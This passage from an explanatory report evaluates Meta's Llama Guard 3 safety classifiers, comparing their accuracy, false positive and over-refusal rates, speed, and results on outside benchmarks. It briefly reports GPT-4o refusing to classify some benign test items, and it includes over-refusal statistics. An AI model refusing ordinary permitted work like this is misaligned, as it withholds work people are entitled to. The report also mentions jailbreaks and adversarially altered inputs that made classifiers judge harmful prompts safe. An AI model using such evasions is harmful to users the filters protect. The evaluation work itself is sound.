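The paper also omits the model card's results on XSTest, a public test set. The false positive rate is 0.044 for the 8B model, 0.068 for the plain 1B and 0.152 for 1B-INT4, and the F1 scores, in the same order, are 0.884, 0.821 and 0.737. Compression more than doubled the share of harmless messages that the 1B model blocks on this test. Meta advises developers to use the 8B model when they have the resources to run it.

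### Speed on a phone

On a Motorola Razr, using only the CPU, 1B-INT4 produced its first token within 2.5 seconds and generated at least 30 tokens per second. The time to the first token matters more because that token already contains the verdict, and the rest of an answer such as "unsafe, S1" takes only about another eighth of a second. Most of the delay comes from reading the template and the conversation, so a longer conversation should take longer to check.

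An app that filters both input and output adds this delay twice to each exchange. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that current safeguard models still take seconds per check on ordinary processors, and uses Llama Guard 3 as the teacher for smaller classifiers.

### Training the Vision model

The Vision model takes text and images together as input, because a text classifier cannot correctly classify a question like "how do I make this?" when "this" is in a photo. It is built on Llama 3.2 11B Vision, a Llama 3.1 text model to which Meta added an image encoder and layers that feed the encoder's output into the language model.

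Chi and colleagues fine-tuned the 11B model on 22,500 examples for prompt classification and 40,034 for response classification. People wrote the prompts and paired them with images. Meta's Llama models then generated harmless and harmful replies, with jailbreaks to elicit the harmful ones. Either people or Llama 3.1 405B labeled the examples. Meta also reused text examples from the 8B model's training data, adding a dummy image to each.

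The Vision model has a stricter privacy rule than the text models. If a user uploads a photo of a real person and asks "What makes her famous?", any reply that tries to identify her counts as unsafe, even if the name is wrong. Under the general definition of Privacy (S7), naming a film star would be fine. An app that describes news photos would therefore have many correct captions blocked unless its developer rewrote or removed S7. Removing it would also switch off the other privacy checks.

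Meta optimized the 11B model for English and for one image per prompt. A conversation can have several turns, but the model cannot compare two pictures. Meta also advises against using it on images alone or text alone. Its documentation excludes AI-generated images, which is a major limitation for an app that accepts uploads from the public. Under the Llama 3.2 licence, people and companies based in the European Union may not use the model directly, but they may use products that contain it.

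The resolution at which the model processes images is unclear. Chi and colleagues write that the software rescales each image into four chunks of 560 × 560 pixels, while Meta's model card, *Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision*, gives a single size of 224 × 224. The four chunks together have 25 times as many pixels as the single smaller image. At the smaller size, a threat written in small print on a sign could easily become unreadable.

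### Why replies are easier to judge than prompts

On Meta's internal test set, the Vision model did far better on replies than on prompts:

| Model | Task | Precision | Recall | F1 | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Prompts | 0.891 | 0.623 | 0.733 | 0.052 |
| GPT-4o | Prompts | 0.544 | 0.843 | 0.661 | 0.485 |
| GPT-4o mini | Prompts | 0.488 | 0.943 | 0.643 | 0.681 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Responses | 0.961 | 0.916 | 0.938 | 0.016 |
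| GPT-4o | Responses | 0.579 | 0.788 | 0.667 | 0.243 |
| GPT-4o mini | Responses | 0.526 | 0.820 | 0.641 | 0.313 |

As an input filter, the 11B model would miss 38% of the unsafe prompts. Chi and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. For example, a user might ask "how do I buy this" about a photo of several objects, and the question may be harmless for one object but not for another. Nothing in the prompt shows which object the user means, but the reply usually makes it clear because it has to be about something in particular. Chi and colleagues recommend response classification for such cases.

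The Vision model's F1 of 0.938 on replies is practically the same as the 8B model's on English text, with fewer than half the false positives. The two test sets differ, so these results don't show that the Vision model is the better classifier. The Llama Guard 4 card on NVIDIA's website implies that the Vision model scores much lower on a newer test set.

GPT-4o sometimes refused to classify an item, and Chi and colleagues counted each refusal as a verdict of "unsafe", so the comparison with GPT-4o is less informative than it looks. Suppose GPT-4o refused 20 out of 100 safe items and wrongly flagged 10 of the other 80. The reported false positive rate would be 0.30, but the rate among the items it classified would be 0.125. Counting refusals this way also raises recall, since a refusal on an unsafe item counts as a correct answer.

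Counting refusals this way is defensible because an app that gets no verdict may have to block the message anyway. But Chi and colleagues do not report how many times GPT-4o refused, so we can't tell how much of its 0.485 rate on prompts comes from refusals and how much from wrong verdicts. Like GPT-4 in the 8B model's tests, GPT-4o also had no training on Meta's labels.

By category, F1 on replies ranges from 0.698 for Child Sexual Exploitation to 0.995 for Indiscriminate Weapons. Specialized Advice (0.764) and Sex-Related Crimes (0.797) are also weak, while Defamation reaches 0.967. The low score for child exploitation is the most worrying because a miss can be so serious. But Chi and colleagues report only F1 for each category, so the low score could reflect missed abuse, harmless replies wrongly flagged, or both.

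Chi and colleagues tested deliberate attacks and found that altered inputs caused most of the harmful prompts to be classified as safe. Response classification was more robust when only the prompt was altered.

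## How the models did when tested on new data

When Meta released Llama Guard 4 in April 2025, it also ran the 8B and Vision models on a new test set, and both scored far lower than in 2024. Outside researchers have reported lower scores too. When the 8B model scored lower, it was usually because it missed unsafe messages.

### Meta's second test of the 8B and Vision models

The Llama Guard 4 model card, in the copy on Hugging Face, gives the new model's scores and how far they differ from its predecessors' scores. Subtracting the differences yields the older models' results:

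| Test set | Older model | Recall | FPR | F1 | F1, Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 8B | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Text in seven other languages | 8B | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| One image | 11B Vision | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Several images | 11B Vision | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.52 |

In 2024 Meta reported an F1 of 0.939 for the 8B model on English replies and 0.938 for the Vision model. The new figures also come from judging replies, so the drop must be due to the test set or how Meta averaged the results.

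Part of the drop in F1 comes from a smaller share of unsafe replies in the test set. The English scores are consistent with about 15% of replies being unsafe, compared with about 43% in 2024. At 43%, the same recall and false positive rate would give an F1 of about 0.71, so the change in share accounts for a little under half of the drop. This estimate is rough because Meta averaged the scores over categories.

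Recall and FPR do not depend on the mix of safe and unsafe examples, and both got worse in English. Recall fell from 0.93 to 0.65, and the FPR rose from 0.04 to 0.14. Averaging may explain some of this. Meta now gives all 13 categories equal weight, so a few weak categories can worsen the averages even if they contain few examples.

Equal weighting can't explain most of the Vision model's drop. The new F1 score is 0.30, but an equal-weight average of the 2024 category scores would have been at least 0.698, the score of the model's weakest category that year. The new items are probably much harder, or Meta labelled them by different rules.

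The multilingual row is an average over languages, so category weights don't affect it. The 8B model's false positive rate in that row is about the same as in 2024, but recall fell from 0.81 to 0.45, which means the model missed more than half of the unsafe replies.

Meta describes Llama Guard 4 as a drop-in replacement for the 8B and 11B Vision models, and keeps the 1B model for phones and other small devices. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, handles text and images, and was trained on data from both predecessors, with added multilingual examples and conversations containing several images. Its clearest gain over the Vision model is on conversations with several images, although Meta gave the Vision model only the last image in each. On multilingual text, its F1 was the same as the 8B model's and its recall was two points lower.

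### The 8B model on public test sets

Several outside tests put the 8B model ahead of Llama Guard 4 on text. The broadest is *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), in which a group at Alibaba presents a classifier of that name and compares it with existing ones on ten public sets of prompts and seven of responses. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Model | Prompts, mean | Responses, mean | Over-refusal prompts | XSTest responses |
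|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.736 | 0.728 | 0.367 | 0.926 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.681 | 0.679 | 0.340 | 0.893 |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 0.679 | 0.575 | 0.154 | 0.773 |
| WildGuard 7B (Allen Institute for AI) | 0.766 | 0.766 | 0.092 | 0.917 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict (Alibaba) | 0.777 | 0.836 | 0.100 | 0.822 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 0.828 | 0.857 | 0.419 | 0.888 |

The 8B model did best on the tests where false alarms matter most. It scored highest of all the models listed on XSTest responses. Only the two YuFeng-XGuard models beat it on the over-refusal set, which tests whether a classifier flags harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

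Llama Guard 3 8B recognised openly harmful requests, with an F1 of 0.995 on SimpleSafetyTests, but had trouble with disguised ones. Its F1 ranged from 0.617 to 0.985 across three sets of attack prompts, while YuFeng-XGuard 8B stayed above 0.94. If every prompt in the hardest set is an attack, an F1 of 0.617 means Llama Guard 3 8B caught about 45% of them.

On multilingual prompts, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.685 on the PolyGuard test set and 0.461 on RTP-LX, a collection of toxic text in many languages. The RTP-LX score may have more to do with policy than with language, because Meta's categories don't include profanity or ordinary insults. Scores on this set depend heavily on how strictly a classifier defines harmful text. Qwen3Guard 8B scored 0.489 in its loose setting and 0.848 in its strict one.

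Two other groups found similar averages. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean F1 of 0.60 for the 8B model over six existing multilingual test sets, against 0.55 for Llama Guard 4. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.677 on text prompts and 0.619 on responses, and Llama Guard 4 scored lower on both. These results are a reason to compare the two models before switching a text-only application to Llama Guard 4.

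### Few false alarms and many misses

Zhao and colleagues also built a test set of their own from 17 laws, draft laws and guidelines on AI, covering 13 language settings. Language models extracted rules from these documents and wrote four kinds of items:

- **Seed queries** come in pairs, one that breaks a rule and a closely related one that complies with it.
- **Refined queries** put the same intent into professional or bureaucratic language. The safe versions mention forbidden things for a legitimate purpose.
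- **Attack-enhanced queries** are refined unsafe queries with extra text designed to trick a classifier into judging them safe. They have no safe versions, so there is no FPR for them.
- **Responses** are borderline answers to the refined unsafe queries.

| Items | Recall, 8B | FPR, 8B | Recall, 1B | FPR, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed queries | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Refined queries | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
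| Attack-enhanced queries | 0.05 | n/a | 0.44 | n/a |
| Responses | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The 8B model flagged 3% of the unsafe refined queries and 1% of the safe ones. The low false positive rate mostly reflects how rarely the model flagged anything. A lower threshold might catch more unsafe queries, but probably not enough, because the two rates are so close.

A mismatch between the tested rules and Meta's 14 categories explains much of this. Some of the rules are duties for people who develop or deploy AI, and a request to get around such a duty may fit none of the categories. Other classifiers with fixed categories also did badly on the refined queries, with a recall of 0.04 for Qwen3Guard 8B and 0.00 for OpenAI's moderation service. Zhao and colleagues gave the relevant rule to models that accept a policy, including their own BabelGuard-7B, but they class the Llama Guard family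 as having fixed categories. A fairer test would add each rule to Llama Guard's template as a custom category.

Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, came closer to such a test. They started from questions that experts in six African countries had written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for each question, and two other models wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. Abdullahi and colleagues then translated rules and conversations into ten African languages, none of which Meta lists as supported. The table shows F1, with the ordinary chat model Llama 3.1 8B for comparison:

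| Model | All in English | African language, English rules | All in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.502 | 0.445 | 0.376 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.962 | 0.773 | 0.697 |

Language accounts for a 0.126 drop in the 8B classifier's score, but its English score was already poor. If half of all conversations broke the rules, a program that flagged every conversation would get an F1 of 0.67.

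The classifier's score changed when only the language of the rules changed, so its prompt apparently included them. But the chat model, built on the same Llama 3.1 8B base, applied the English rules almost perfectly. Meta's training on a fixed list of categories may have made the classifier worse at following other rules. The prompt format may also have suited the chat model better.

### Financial, legal and code-related messages

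The 8B model does not always raise few false alarms. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, took more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents and generated a safe counterpart for each unsafe item, so about half of the test set is safe. They report F1 and recall for each domain, from which precision follows:

*precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1)*

On finance, an F1 of 0.496 and a recall of 0.490 imply a precision of about 0.50, which is what random flagging would achieve. On law, precision is about 0.40. These figures are approximate, especially if Kang and colleagues averaged the scores over risk categories before reporting them.

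Specialized Advice (S6) is a likely cause, since it covers financial and legal advice, including advice that Kang and colleagues' rules would allow. The first Llama Guard did not have this category, and the same calculation gives it a precision of about 0.97 on finance and 0.75 on law, although it flagged very little. Llama Guard 2 had the category, and its precision was about 0.5 in both domains. A bank or law firm could test this explanation by removing S6 from the template.

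The 8B model did best on cybersecurity, with an F1 of 0.816, and worst on code generation, with 0.138. The code generation items concern insecure or biased programs, which Meta's categories do not mention. Kang and colleagues include misuse of code interpreters under cybersecurity. Their main results combine it with malware, phishing and other attacks, so those results neither confirm nor contradict Meta's figures for Code Interpreter Abuse. The other public test sets described here consist of ordinary messages and replies, so they don't test tool calls either.

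### Why the 1B model performed like a coin toss

In Zhao and colleagues' test, the 1B model flagged about 45% of both safe and unsafe items, which is no better than random guessing. Kang and colleagues found recall between 0.44 and 0.53 in every domain, with precision of about 0.5. The two papers share authors, so they are not fully independent.

These results are hard to reconcile with the English F1 of 0.899 and false positive rate of 0.090 that Meta reported for the same model. The 1B model's rates barely changed between seed queries, refined queries and responses, though even a weak classifier should do better on easy items than on hard ones. This could happen if its verdicts depended little on the messages, perhaps because the software filled in the prompt template incorrectly.

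A user, jamie-de, reported in *Seems not working correctly?* that the 1B model labeled requests for bomb-making instructions "safe" and attached illogical categories to the messages it flagged, while the 8B model worked as expected. When a member of Meta's Llama team asked for examples, jamie-de replied that the template had not been applied correctly.

There is no evidence that either research group made the same mistake, but developers can check for it by running a few clearly harmful and harmless messages through the finished software before relying on its classifications.

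The coin-toss result also undermines the conclusion in *POLY-GUARD* that smaller classifiers can be better. The paper cites as evidence the 1B model's higher average F1 (0.485, against 0.423 for the 8B). But on a test set that is half unsafe, flagging a random half of the items gives an F1 of 0.50. The 1B model scored higher because it flagged more items, and there is no sign that it could tell safe from unsafe.

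### The Vision model on reasoning and answers

*GuardTrace-VL* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the Vision model on 2,000 items, each with a question, a model's written reasoning and its final answer. Most questions came with an image. An item could be unsafe because of the reasoning alone, for example if the reasoning explained how to open a locked electrical box while the answer advised calling a professional.

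The Vision model had an accuracy of 0.667 and a mean F1 of 0.733, compared with a mean F1 of 0.796 for Llama Guard 4 and 0.931 for Xiang and colleagues' own classifier. About 54% of the items were unsafe, so a program that flagged everything would have had an F1 of 0.70. Together, these figures suggest that the Vision model caught about 85% of unsafe items but also flagged about 55% of safe ones. In Meta's second test, by contrast, it caught only 31% of unsafe items and flagged 9% of safe ones.

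The task is very different from what Meta trained the Vision model to do. The training examples were questions and replies, without long reasoning that discusses a harmful request before declining it. Some of the images were AI-generated or designed as jailbreaks, and Meta's documentation excludes AI-generated images. The model has also done badly on pictures without text, another use that Meta advises against.

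### Whether the rival classifiers are really better

Most of these comparisons come from groups presenting a competing classifier, and some of their choices favour their own model. For example, the training data for YuFeng-XGuard drew heavily on S-Eval, a collection of safety tests that is also one of its benchmarks. Without S-Eval, its lead over the 8B model in classifying responses shrinks from 0.129 to 0.091.

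Results for the same model and test set can also differ widely between papers. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports an F1 of 0.461 for the 8B model on RTP-LX prompts, while Zhao and colleagues report 0.64. The two groups may have used different languages, labels or prompt formats. Because results can vary this much, a difference of a few points between classifiers in separate papers is weak evidence that one is better.

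The labels are another source of error. For their own test set, Zhao and colleagues kept an item only if at least four of five AI models agreed on its label. Individual human annotators agreed with those labels 81.6% of the time overall and 72.6% on responses. Many people would therefore also call some of the 8B model's "misses" safe.

Even so, the 8B model does seem to trail some newer classifiers. PolyGuard, a multilingual classifier unrelated to Kang and colleagues' similarly named benchmark, beats it on average in the prompt tests of *YuFeng-XGuard* and of Zhu and colleagues, and in Zhao and colleagues' average over existing test sets. None of these groups made PolyGuard, so bias toward their own model does not explain its lead.

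The 8B model is much faster than some of its rivals. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, Zhao and colleagues measured 0.11 seconds per item for the 8B model, 0.33 for Qwen3Guard 8B, 0.77 for their version of PolyGuard and 13.3 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, which reasons at length before answering.

### Using the 8B model to judge other models

Researchers also use the 8B model to measure how often chatbots give unsafe answers, and its errors then affect the results:

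*measured rate = recall × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)*

If a chatbot gives unsafe replies to 40% of hostile prompts in languages other than English, the measured rate would be about 34% with the recall and false positive rate that Meta reported for such replies in 2024. With the figures from Meta's second test, it would be about 20%, half the true rate.

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, reduced this risk by scoring chatbots in 12 European languages with both the 8B model and PolyGuard, and using GPT-4o-mini to decide when the two disagreed. This corrects some of the 8B model's misses, but an unsafe answer that both classifiers miss never reaches GPT-4o-mini.

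Meta does not list six of the 12 languages as supported: Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. Krasnodębska and colleagues measured an average unsafe-answer rate of 18.5% for Llama 3.1 8B in these six languages and 2.0% in the other six. If the judges miss more unsafe answers in the unsupported languages, chatbots will look safer there than they are, and the measured gap will be too small. The true gap is therefore probably at least as wide, unless the judges also raise more false alarms in those languages.
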